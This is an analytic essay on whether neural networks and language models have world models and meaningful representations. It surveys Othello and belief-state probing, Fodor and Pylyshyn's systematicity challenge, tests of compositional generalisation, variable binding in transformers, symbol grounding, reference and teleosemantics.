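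There is contrary evidence from another kind of task. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on symbols from a process with hidden states. Imagine a machine that prints letters and has two settings, A and B. It prints "x" 80 per cent of the time in setting A and 20 per cent of the time in setting B. Someone who starts with no idea of the setting and then sees an "x" should raise the probability of A from 0.5 to

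(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If the machine sometimes changes its setting, the observer also has to account for a possible change before the next letter. Shai and colleagues call the resulting set of probabilities a "belief state", a technical term that does not imply belief in the philosopher's sense.

With three hidden states, each set of probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle. For one of the processes that Shai and colleagues used, the points for an ideal observer's probabilities form a fractal. A weighted sum of the network's final activations reproduced this fractal closely. The network had therefore encoded how likely each hidden state was, not just which one was most likely. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, its activations also carried information about the future beyond the next symbol, although the network was trained only to predict that symbol.

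This conflicts with any general claim that networks learn only what the next step requires. It does not contradict the results on Manhattan, where there were millions of states instead of three and the training data, made up of shortest routes, omitted most histories. Whether a network forms a coherent model seems to depend a good deal on how many states the domain has and how thoroughly the data cover them.

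### Features, consistency and simulation

Much of the disagreement comes from using "world model" for claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that a network has states that track features of its environment. Li and colleagues require roughly this of a world model, and deliberately leave the effects of actions for later work. The evidence for this weakest claim is strong. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The models had also learned similar features.

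A stronger claim is that these states form a single model that stays consistent however the system reached its present state. The evidence for this is mixed. Networks come close in small domains with varied training data but fall well short on shortest taxi routes, even with the 2026 improvements. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks trained on simulations of many physical systems. Across eight kinds of physical system and 25 test conditions, performance depended heavily on the conditions. Larger networks and more complex data sometimes helped but did not reliably remove the weaknesses.

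The strongest claim is that a system can run its model offline, to plan or to work out what would happen if it acted differently. This is what Craik had in mind, and engineers can build systems that do it. *Orbit-Planner* (2026) describes a model for steering satellites around obstacles. After eight steps of observation, the model receives a list of actions and predicts its future inner states for up to 50 steps without further observations. A probe could read the satellite's position, velocity and fuel from these predicted states with little error, though it was less accurate for rotation.

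It is harder to show that a language model simulates situations internally. Claude 3.5 Haiku plans when it chooses a rhyme before starting a line, and interventions confirmed that the choice shapes the line. But the planned word is part of the model's own output. Showing simulation would require finding internal states that represent a sequence of possible situations, then changing an early one to see whether the later ones and the final decision change to match. Current language models can also write out the successive positions of a puzzle before they answer. This counts as simulation, but much of it takes place in the text, so it is weak evidence that the activations could do the same alone.

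### How coherent are people's models?

A standard that people fail is a poor test of whether a machine has a world model. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that most of the people they asked wrongly placed San Diego west of Reno, presumably because California is mostly west of Nevada. Michael McCloskey and colleagues found in 1980 that many students expected a ball shot out of a curved tube to keep curving, although all of them had seen thrown objects move. Kepler had a model of the solar system even though he did not find Newton's law from planetary orbits, so failing to find that law does not show that a machine lacks such a model.

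People recover from detours much better than the network trained on shortest routes. But a driver who takes a wrong turn can look at the street signs, whereas the network received only a list of turns. A fairer comparison would be with someone who directs a taxi by telephone from memory. Many people would probably do badly at that too, though they would be unlikely to describe streets that cross in mid-air. Fodor's standard is also modest. He requires only that folk psychology be largely true of beliefs, and people with inconsistent beliefs can still act on them in the ordinary way.

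### Whether a coherent model would be enough for understanding

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that even a perfect world model would leave out part of what people mean by understanding. They take a world model to be a representation of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They claim that understanding does not consist in having such a representation, but not that machines cannot understand.

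Their first case is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. Someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input, and the chain reaction tests whether 641 has any divisors other than 1 and itself. One domino, which would fall only if the machine found such a divisor, never falls. One explanation, from a model that tracks every domino, is that its neighbours never fell either. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, and "prime" does not describe the state of any domino.

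Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about mathematical proofs. Someone can check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones and still not see why the steps come in that order, or which one contains the main idea. They also discuss Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits. A student could picture electrons jumping between orbits and not know that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at particular frequencies. Following Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi hold that such a student does not understand the theory, because that requires knowing what problem it was meant to solve.

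One could reply that a world model may include abstract states, such as a state for "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can count as a state, no failure of understanding could count against the world-model view, and the view would build understanding into the states instead of explaining it. This is a fair complaint about the general view, but particular claims about abstract states remain testable. Suppose a network is given many domino computers with different layouts. Researchers could look for a state that depends on whether the input is prime but not on the layout, then change that state to see whether the network predicts that a different domino will fall. "The disc on e5 is mine" is already an abstract state in this sense, since very different lists of moves can make it true.

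The cases of the proof and Bohr's theory are harder to answer this way. A representation of how electrons behave need not include why a physicist would propose that behavior. A system could also represent those reasons, but they are facts about physicists and their problems, so a complete model of the atom would not contain them.

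## Does a world model need sentence-like structure?

Neural networks carry any models they have of boards, streets or orbits in activations, which are lists of numbers rather than sentences. Fodor thought such lists were not enough for a theory of mind. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. If their argument is right, a network can have an accurate model of its surroundings and still lack the structure that thinking needs.

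### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with their opponents that minds contain representations, but disagreed about whether those representations have parts. In a system they called "classical", the symbol for a complex thought contains the symbols for its parts, and mental processes depend on how those symbols are arranged. In the networks of the 1980s, a unit might be labeled "John loves the girl", but the label was only for the reader's benefit, and no part of the unit corresponded to John.

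Fodor and Pylyshyn compared such a network to someone who learns English from a phrase book. This person could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals don't either. On their view, an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. They made the same point about inference. One could build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or one that draws such conclusions only from premises it acquired on a Tuesday, but they thought that no mind is like this.

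*Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain why thought is systematic, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of units and connections, they have not offered an alternative to it. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as an account of how brains carry out symbol processing, but they denied that this would be a new theory of the mind, any more than a theory of molecules is a new theory of geology.

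The dilemma is about explanation. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates it with minds that can have exactly four thoughts: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of four unstructured items would be enough to produce everything these minds do, and might even be the most efficient way to build them. But a list could just as easily have three items, so it does not explain why all these minds have all four thoughts. Two names, one relation and a rule for combining them do explain it, because any mind that has them can form all four.

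A connectionist could stipulate that every network with a unit for aRb also has one for bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that it is "not enough just to stipulate systematicity", since one must also specify a mechanism that enforces it. The only such mechanism they knew of was a classical system.

Even classical systems do not guarantee systematicity. As Goodale and Mascarenhas concede, someone could write a grammar in which "a" may come only before "R", and a system using it could think aRb but not bRa. They claim that a classical system would need an extra rule to have this gap, whereas a network would not. The classical explanation therefore depends on which systems count as simple or natural, which makes it weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn's rhetoric suggests.

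### Structure in vectors

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that thoughts have structure and looked for a way to put that structure into a network. In *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987), he describes his method, the tensor product representation, which uses one vector for each thing and another for each role it can play. To put a thing in a role, the network multiplies every number in the thing's vector by every number in the role's vector. It then adds up the results for all the roles.

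Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (5, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). Without the verb, the two thoughts are as follows.

| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Product for the lover | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 1, 1 |
| Product for the loved one | 5, −5, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| Sum | 6, −4, 3, 1 | 6, 4, 3, −1 |

The network can recover who loves whom from the sum. To find the lover in the first thought, it multiplies each pair of numbers by the lover's vector, (1, 1), adds the two products and halves the result. This gives (6 − 4)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is John. The same vectors and procedure produce both thoughts, so a network that uses this method for one has what it needs to produce the other.

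Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, were not satisfied. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if the first occurs whenever the second does. For example, anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John". But the list (1, 2) does not occur anywhere in 6, −4, 3, 1. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that something that isn't there can't cause anything, so no process in the network could respond to the constituent for John. At most, they argued, the vector represented a structure without having one. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) made a similar objection to a later version of Smolensky's theory, in which the vectors encode classical trees, the branching diagrams that linguists use to show how a sentence is built.

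They also argued that a theory must make systematicity follow as a matter of natural law, and that Smolensky's does not, because someone could build a network that has the vector for one thought but not the other. Hadley replied in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity* that systematicity is necessary in some connectionist systems in whatever sense it is necessary in classical ones. The grammar that keeps "a" in first place supports Hadley, because it shows that classical systems can also have gaps.

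The objection about causes is partly empirical, and there is evidence against it. In 1990 the philosopher David Chalmers trained a network to turn compressed codes for active sentences into codes for the corresponding passive ones, without unpacking the words first. The process was sensitive to the sentence's structure even though its input contained no separate code for any word. However, the sentences were very simple, and Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, mentions serious technical difficulties with the general claim.

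Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, uses Smolensky's model to argue that if such systems work, connectionists can account for systematic representation without implementing a classical system. Aydede concludes nearly the opposite, that Smolensky's vectors are a language of thought in an unfamiliar physical form if they meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions for a classical system. The first condition is that complex representations are built from simpler ones that determine their content, and the second is that the system's processes respond to this structure. Neither condition depends on how the parts are stored. The same is true of the traditional arguments for a language of thought, which require only that thoughts have reusable parts and that inference be sensitive to them.

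Aydede's reading seems the better one. Programmers still describe a computer as processing symbols when it stores its files in compressed form, and Fodor always presented the language of thought as a hypothesis about psychology, not about storage. But the broader definition leaves Fodor's side with a hypothesis that is easier to confirm and less informative, because a network could now satisfy it while looking nothing like the machines that inspired it.

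### Can a network learn to be systematic?

Smolensky designed the structure of his vectors by hand. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that an ordinary transformer could become systematic through training alone, and presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Their method, "meta-learning for compositionality", trained the network on about 100,000 small artificial languages, each with four words for coloured discs and three words for operations such as repeating or reordering discs.

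In each language, the network received a few examples and a question. The examples might show, for instance, that "dax" means a red disc, "fep" means a blue disc and "dax blicket" means three red discs. The network would then have to infer that "fep blicket" means three blue discs. In the final test, one colour word appeared in the examples only on its own, so the network had to combine it with operations such as "blicket" for the first time. The examples and the question arrived together as one string, and the network's weights did not change during the test. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to the way a large language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

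Lake and Baroni gave the same task to people, who had no practice on other languages of this kind. Millière and Buckner report that the network was as accurate as people and made similar mistakes. GPT-4 answered only 58 per cent correctly. The similarity in mistakes is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had trained their best-performing version partly on people's answers.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested another version, which Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers and described as perfectly systematic. Its original test language has three operations, and they used that language. "Thrice" repeats the colour before it three times, "surround" puts the colour on its left on both sides of the colour on its right, and "after" swaps what is on either side of it. So "red surround blue after blue thrice" means blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red.

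Here blue is the colour that the examples show only on its own. The network could interpret "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which Lake and Baroni had used in their test. When Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the first word to "red", the network gave the right answer for only 46 per cent of the possible assignments of words to meanings, or 64 per cent after they shuffled the order of the examples. Some of the wrong answers fit another way of grouping the words, and counting these as correct raises the figures to 70 and 86 per cent. Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested the network on 100 random phrases in the same language. It interpreted 51 correctly under every assignment and 25 under none.

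Its accuracy also depended on which colour was held out, which should make no difference. On the phrase starting with "red", it was right 62 per cent of the time when the held-out colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples reduced this difference but did not remove it.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "thrice" with other rules. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs.

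| New rule | Did training include outputs of this length? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat two to eight times | yes | learned, but less well as the number rose |
| Repeat once, which changes nothing | no | not learned |
| Repeat nine times | no | not learned |
| Repeat four times, after new training without length four | no | not reliably learned |

The network's failure at nine repetitions is arguably defensible. No operation in the enormous number of languages it was trained on ever produced nine discs, which was some evidence that none could. This defence does not cover its failure at four, which lies between lengths it had seen. It also does not explain why, when the rule was outside the usual range, the network failed to copy an answer that was already among the examples.

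Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give their new tests to people, but they strongly suspect that people would do better. This is hard to doubt for the missing rule of four repetitions, but less obvious for the longer phrases, since people also lose track of nested instructions.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new the test languages were. If one ignores which words stand for which colours and operations, 179 of the 200 validation languages had a combination of operations that the network had already seen in training. The network could therefore have memorised the combinations and used the examples only to find out which word went with which operation. Woydt and colleagues also ran each question ten times and found three languages in which the network was right only about half the time or less. In the worst, with 41 per cent correct, it confused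 a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained "thrice", but several other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear, so a careful reasoner could have worked out that the two words differed.

Woydt and colleagues used a version of the network other than the purely "algebraic" one. Lake and Baroni had designed some versions to imitate human performance, including errors, so a few of these mistakes may be by design. The overlap between the training and validation data is the more damaging finding.

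Other research is more mixed. Millière and Buckner distinguish putting known words into familiar structures from building structures that are deeper than, or different from, any in training. Standard transformers are nearly perfect at the first task on artificial tests, but early studies found that they almost always failed at the second. Later work traced many of these failures to accidental features of the test materials, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence. When researchers removed these features without changing the sentences' meaning, the transformers improved significantly.

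Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even if Lake and Baroni's network had made no mistakes, Fodor and Pylyshyn's question would still be open, because the network's perfect behaviour would still need explaining. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically. Woydt and colleagues add that one systematic network would not contradict them, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would.

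### How networks keep track of what belongs to what

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether its systematic behaviour comes from structured representations. To identify who lives where from the sentence "Anna lives in Rome and Ben lives in Oslo", a network needs to bind each person to the right city. Recording only which names and cities appear would not be enough.

In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models do this with what they called "binding ID" vectors. The model in effect adds a tag to the activation for each person and the same tag to the activation for that person's city:

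Anna + tag 1, Rome + tag 1; Ben + tag 2, Oslo + tag 2.

To answer a question about Anna, the model finds the city whose tag matches hers. If this is how it works, swapping the two cities' tags should make the model answer that Anna lives in Oslo. Interventions of this kind had the predicted effect.

Tagging is very different from a scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, in which "John as lover" and "John as loved one" are two separate features with nothing in common. That scheme doesn't explain why anyone who can think of John in one role can think of him in the other. Tags avoid this problem because the vector for Anna is the same whichever tag it carries, and any tag can go with any city.

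A second group of researchers trained a transformer from scratch on short programs. A program might set a to 5, set b to a, set c to b, and then ask for the value of c. The names are assigned arbitrarily in each program, so remembering that c is usually 5 would not help. According to Millière and Buckner, the network learned to trace these assignments systematically, and developed specialised circuits that used its activations as an addressable memory, storing values for later steps to look up. They also describe a study that identified individual transformer components that label positions and fetch the inputs to an operation.

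Binding a value to a variable is a basic operation of symbolic computing, so these findings favour the view that networks become systematic by implementing something like a symbol system, at least on Aydede's broad definition. The result is unclear on Fodor and McLaughlin's stricter test. A transformer keeps a separate activation for each word it reads, so in one sense "Anna" occurs whenever the whole sentence does. But the vectors for the name and the tag are added together, and there is no obvious fact about whether a vector "occurs" in a sum. Millière and Buckner consider it an open question whether these networks implement a classical architecture, and the evidence covers only a few tasks.

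Fodor and Pylyshyn have not clearly won the argument. They held that systematicity follows from the mind's basic design. A transformer with random weights has the same design as a trained one but cannot bind anything, so the trained network's systematicity must come from training. This suggests that training enforces systematicity, an explanation they did not consider in any detail. Text recombines the same words so often that a reusable method of binding predicts it better, and takes up less of the network, than a list of memorised sentences.

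An explanation of this kind predicts that a network will have gaps where its training data have gaps, as Goodale and Mascarenhas found when they removed outputs of length four. If human thought really has no such gaps, the explanation either does not apply to people or applies only if innate constraints are added. It could still explain why language models are as systematic as they are.

### Machine-checked proofs

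Lake and Baroni's network is small and was trained only on artificial languages, so we can infer little from its failures about the most capable systems. By late 2026, AI systems were producing proofs of major theorems, and a separate program checked every step.

The checking program accepts a step only if it has the right form. A system that could infer P from "P and Q" for some statements but not others, as Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined, would soon get stuck in a long proof about newly defined objects. These proofs are very strong evidence that AI systems can carry out structure-sensitive inference on much harder material than strings of coloured discs. Anyone who thinks neural networks can only match surface patterns has to explain how that produces valid proofs of new theorems.

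Finished proofs are weaker evidence about reliability. A system can make many attempts and keep only what the checker accepts, so a finished proof does not show how often the system got a step wrong.

They also don't show that the structure is inside the network. A proof is a series of sentences in a formal language, and a model that writes out its reasoning can read its own earlier lines. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that adding tape gives a Turing machine more memory without changing its design, whereas adding units to a network turns it into a different network. A language model that writes as it reasons has something like a tape, though the tape can be only as long as the text the model can take in. Together, the network and its text are much closer to a classical machine than the networks of 1988 were, and perhaps some of their systematicity comes from the text.

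A proof of a theorem shows that the system that produced it has certain abilities, but not why a system with one of those abilities should have the others. Explaining this would take the kind of internal evidence that researchers have for binding, and nobody has traced a proof of this length through a network.

### Can maps, vectors and images carry a world model?

The most thorough recent defence of the language of thought is *The Best Game in Town* (2023), by the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum. They do not claim that all representation is sentence-like. They list six properties that sentence-like representations tend to have together:

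- separate parts
- parts that stay the same when they change roles
- a structure of subject and predicate
- logical operators such as "not" and "or"
- availability for many kinds of inference
- abstract content that does not depend on one of the senses

They argue that these properties occur together in unexpected places, including adult vision and the reasoning of infants and animals. For example, people who have seen a picture on a moving object are quicker to recognise the matching word when it appears on the same object. The visual system seems to use a form that is neither picture nor word to keep track of what the object showed.

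Some critics replied that this kind of evidence concerns behaviour, which does not determine representational format. Thomas Griffiths, Sreejan Kumar and Thomas McCoy pointed out that a neural network can acquire a bias towards patterns that are simple to express in symbols, even if no researcher built symbols into it. Others doubt that a representation must be sentence-like to have reusable parts. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued in 2007 that maps have them too, since the same marker can go anywhere on a map and keep its meaning.

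Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that pictures have structure, but they argue in a footnote on David Hume that structure alone is not enough. Hume thought of ideas as rather like images, but the only mental process he officially allowed was the association of ideas, which does not respond to structure. By this standard, a map in the head is useful for thinking only if there are also processes that respond to its structure.

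Othello-GPT illustrates how a world model in this report's sense can lack sentence-like parts. It represents "e5 is mine" and "d5 is mine" as different directions in activation space. If these directions share no component that means "mine", they are like the separate features for John as lover and John as loved one. The format would then not explain why a network that can represent one of these facts can also represent the other. The network can represent both because both squares changed hands constantly in the games it learned from. These representations would still be a world model, because they would match the board and guide the network's moves.

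Formats differ more in what they can leave unspecified. A sentence can leave a question open more easily than a map or one of Johnson-Laird's mental models can. Vectors can leave questions open by carrying probabilities, as in the networks Shai and colleagues studied, whose activations encode how likely each hidden state is. This works well with a few possibilities. But a complete set of probabilities for 20 logically independent yes-or-no questions about a city, such as whether each of 20 bridges is open, would have to cover all 2²⁰ combinations of answers, which is more than a million. If the answers are also statistically independent, 20 numbers are enough. If someone says that at least one of the bridges is closed, the answers are no longer statistically independent, and that one short sentence changes the probability of every combination.

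General claims are even harder to represent on a map. Suppose a driver hears that every bridge north of the station is closed. The driver can cross out those bridges on a map, but if a bridge turns up that the map left out, nothing on the map indicates that it is closed. Someone who remembers the sentence can apply it to the new bridge. A network could get the same result without storing a sentence if it had a process that marked as closed any bridge it added north of the station. That process would have to work for any bridge, and the network would need to have similar processes available for tunnels, for roads to the south, and for whatever else the driver might hear about. A system that could build such processes on demand from parts it already had would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's two defining conditions for a classical system, even if it represented the city with a map.

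## Is a model trained on text about the world?

A driver who remembers that every bridge north of the station is closed is thinking about bridges. A language model trained only on text might have a state that combines with other states the way the driver's thought combines with other thoughts, but bridges have affected the model only through what people wrote. That state might represent bridges, or only how people use the word "bridge".

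### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one string of characters with other strings, and looking those up only leads to more. Harnad thought computers that manipulate symbols by their shape are in the same position, since their symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how such symbols could have a meaning of their own. Harnad proposed connecting some of them to sensory representations, such as stored patterns of how horses look. A learner could then pick up others from descriptions, for example "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes".

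Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a similar problem arises for language models, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. They also object to Harnad's solution, because connecting a symbol to a stored image only links one representation to another, and we still have to explain what makes the image represent horses. They make the same objection to grounding words in other words, in the shared understanding of two speakers, or in a database of facts. They think the kind of grounding that matters is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is what matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

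Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of the sceptical case in a 2020 thought experiment. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers. When she mentions coconuts, it replies much as the other speaker would have, though it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal to one. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus has not learned what the messages mean, and that a system trained only on the form of language could not learn meaning either.

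They also expected some questions to expose the octopus, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions well, so this part of the argument has not held up. But the part about meaning does not depend on that prediction, and Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the speakers may never notice the change. Lisa Miracchi Titus made a related point in 2024. If statistics about which words occur together explain what ChatGPT writes, then the meanings of the words play no part in the explanation, and fluent writing is not evidence of understanding.

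Goldstein and Levinstein think it is unclear whether the octopus represents the catapult. They suggest that the octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the signals, as scientists do about things too small to see. That seems possible, but on Fodor's theory a hypothesis is a thought built from simpler symbols, which need content of their own. A physicist can think of a particle as "whatever left this track" because the physicist can already think about tracks. The octopus at least knows about rocks and currents, but a system with nothing but signals could only think of a catapult as something that stands in certain relations to other unknown things. That description fits far too many things, as the pebbles and villages illustrated.

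### Breaking the links between cats and an activation

The following application of asymmetric dependence to language models is not Fodor's own. Suppose text about cats reliably causes an activation, K, in a text-only model. Cats can also cause K, but only by causing people to write about them, which in turn causes K. On Fodor's theory, K means the cause that the others depend on but that does not depend on them.

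To break the first step, suppose everyone starts calling cats "blims" and stops using the old word. Cats no longer cause anyone to write "cat", but the model's weights have not changed, so the word "cat" in a prompt would still cause K. To break the second step, suppose an engineer edits the weights so that talk of cats no longer causes K. Then cats do not cause K either, because they caused it only through text. The link between cats and K therefore depends on the link between text and K, and not the reverse. By Fodor's conditions, K seems to mean the word "cat", or talk of cats, but not cats.

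The same reasoning seemed to imply that a person's symbol DOG means a pattern on the retina, and the reply to that problem can also be given here. K probably has many independent textual causes. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, some features respond to the same concept in English, French and Chinese. If "cat" stopped causing K, then "kitten", the French "chat" and "the animal purring on the sofa" might still cause it, so K does not mean the word "cat". But each of these expressions would also cause K without the others, so none is the basic cause on which the rest depend, and the theory may give K no content at all.

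The routes to K share only a connection with cats, just as the stimulations that cause DOG share only a connection with dogs, so K's content is unlikely to be a list of strings. But it could still be "talk of cats". A librarian might put a green sticker on every book about cats, including novels and books on extinct species. The sticker classifies books, even though nobody could explain the classification without mentioning cats.

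Another reply is that training would not have produced K if cats had never existed, because nobody would have written about them. But this concerns how K came to be linked to cats, and Fodor required the dependence to hold now. He relied on that requirement to say that a child who learned about aardvarks only from pictures still thinks about aardvarks.

The model is treated differently from the child because of what each would do now. A child who discovers that the animal behind the fence is a painted board will stop thinking that it is an aardvark, and could go and look at a real one. A text-only model with fixed weights cannot check anything against a cat, but it can make a weaker kind of correction. If a story mentions a cat in a photograph and later explains that the animal was a fox, a good model will continue the story as one about a fox. Researchers could look for a state in the model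 that tracks the animal in the story rather than the word "cat". Finding one would be evidence that the state is not about the word, but it might still be only about what the text describes.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the causal objection by appealing to long causal chains. Cats cause text about cats, and the text causes activations, so cats are among the causes of the activations. They also argue that causal theories must allow for several kinds of causal connection. The philosopher Dennis Stampe held that a barometer reading represents a storm because a fall in air pressure causes both, even though neither causes the other.

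These points answer the complaint that the model has no causal connection with cats, but they do not show which link in the chain K represents. A longer chain makes that link harder to identify, because the chain also includes a writer's beliefs about cats. One could say that even the barometer represents only the pressure, and that people infer the storm from it. Williams raises another difficulty for such indirect links. People often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the occurrence of a word is a poor guide to whether the thing it refers to is present.

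Fodor's treatment of elms offers a better argument that a language model's symbols can be about the world. If experts can connect an ordinary person's symbol to elms, perhaps people who write about cats can serve as a language model's instruments for detecting cats. But the person in Fodor's example can still consult an expert, while a model with fixed weights and no outside contact has only what past experts wrote. A chatbot that can search the web, or ask its user whether the animal has whiskers, has a current link more like the person's.

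Image input changes the result more directly. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini process pictures and words in a shared space, so a photograph of a cat might also cause K. If an engineer then broke the link between text and K, cats could still cause K through a camera, so the link with text would no longer be basic. But certain pixel patterns would still cause K if cats changed their appearance, so the problem of the retina returns. Fodor's theory has this problem with people too, so a model with a camera is in about the same position as a person.

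### Words that inherit their reference

The word "cat" in the model's output might be about cats even if K is not. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone because of a chain of use that goes back to the naming. A pupil who overhears the name "Aristotle" and knows nothing else about him can still use it to refer to him. In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that language models could inherit reference from human users in a similar way, if the models belong to our linguistic community.

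Koch develops the argument in detail in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. If a random letter generator printed "Kripke was a philosopher", the name would not refer to Kripke. A language model differs because its use of the name comes from earlier uses that did refer to him, and training preserves the connection. Koch argues that this holds for names and many general terms, and that the octopus is therefore a poor test of reference. The test assumes that a speaker must be able to connect a word to the world unaided, which most people who use the name "Aristotle" cannot do.

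Intentions are the main obstacle to the view that a language model's words refer. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as before. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet starts a new chain of use. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether reference requires intentions that a language model could not have. Koch argues that it does not, while assuming for the sake of argument that models have no mental states like ours. Jessica Pepp also defends the possibility that language models can refer without intentions.

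*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes the opposite view. An expression can stand for different things on different occasions, and the paper holds that only the speaker's intentions can determine which. In practice, the surrounding text often seems to be enough. If a model writes that Paris is a town in Texas, its use of "Paris" follows earlier uses of the name for the Texas town, not the French capital. But sometimes the text fits two readings equally well, and a human writer may still have meant one of them. For a model to have meant one, something inside it would presumably have to distinguish the two, so the dispute is again about inner states.

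A speaker or machine can produce words that refer to something without having an inner state that represents it. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who speaks no French but reads French sentences aloud by their sound. The sentences may well mean something, but we can't tell from their meaning what the speaker believes. Similarly, Fodor's machine for answering questions about baseball might print a name that refers to Robin Roberts without having any state that is about him. Koch's argument, if it works, shows that we can take a chatbot's statement about Warsaw at face value, as true or false of the city, but not that the activations that produced the statement represent Warsaw.

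*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if language models can refer at all, it is because people's practice of referring to things has left traces in the relations among words, and training turns these traces into stable numerical relations inside the model. This plausibly explains how information about the world gets into the model, but it leaves open whether the numerical relations represent the things themselves or only people's practice of referring to them.

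### Teleosemantics: what a state is for

Teleosemantics explains content by function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Its function is to pump, because pumping helped the ancestors of animals with hearts to survive and so explains why hearts exist now. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has this function, so we can say that it has failed. Teleosemantics treats misrepresentation as the same sort of failure. If the function of a frog's state is to occur when there is a fly, the state misrepresents when it occurs without one.

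Teleosemanticists disagree about how a state gets its function and which part of its history matters. In 1988 Fred Dretske proposed that a state can get its function through learning. A state that already indicates some condition comes to control a movement because it indicates that condition, and indicating it becomes the state's function. Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use a state. Snapping has helped frogs only when there was food in front of them, so on her account the state that makes a frog snap means that there is food there. Karen Neander looks instead at what produces the state. Toads evolved visual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and she holds that the states represent things of that kind, although they were useful because the things were usually flies.

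Nicholas Shea broadens the account to cover anything that stabilises behaviour, including learning from feedback and an individual's own survival as well as natural selection. In Williams's summary, the frog's disposition to snap at little black things became stable because these things tended to be flies, or nutritious. The frog therefore fails at its task when it catches a black thing that is neither.

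Fodor objected that selection cannot draw such fine distinctions. Nearly all the small dark moving things near frogs were flies. A frog that aimed at flies and a frog that aimed at small dark moving things would have caught the same insects and left the same number of offspring, so evolutionary history gives us no reason to prefer one description. But a frog that snaps at a moving lead pellet has made a mistake only if its state means "fly". Fodor concluded that teleosemantics had not solved the disjunction problem.

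The usual reply is that selection depends on causes as well as on which animals survived. Flies kept frogs alive because they were nutritious, not because they were dark, and frogs that ate only dark pellets would have died. But the darkness of flies also helps explain why the frog's state persisted, since frogs used it to find them. Millikan and Shea give more weight to why the catch was useful, and Neander to how the state detected it. Selection therefore excludes many candidate contents, but a theorist still has to say which part of the explanation determines content.

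K responds to patterns in text, as the toad's state responds to dark moving shapes. K may therefore represent those patterns on an account like Neander's, but on an account like Shea's it represents whatever made responding to them successful in training, which could be a fact about cats.

Donald Davidson's Swampman example shows an awkward consequence of relying on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of a person. The duplicate would talk and behave as the person does, but no process selected its states for anything, so according to teleosemantics they represent nothing. Fodor's theory avoids this consequence because it concerns how a symbol's causes depend on one another now.

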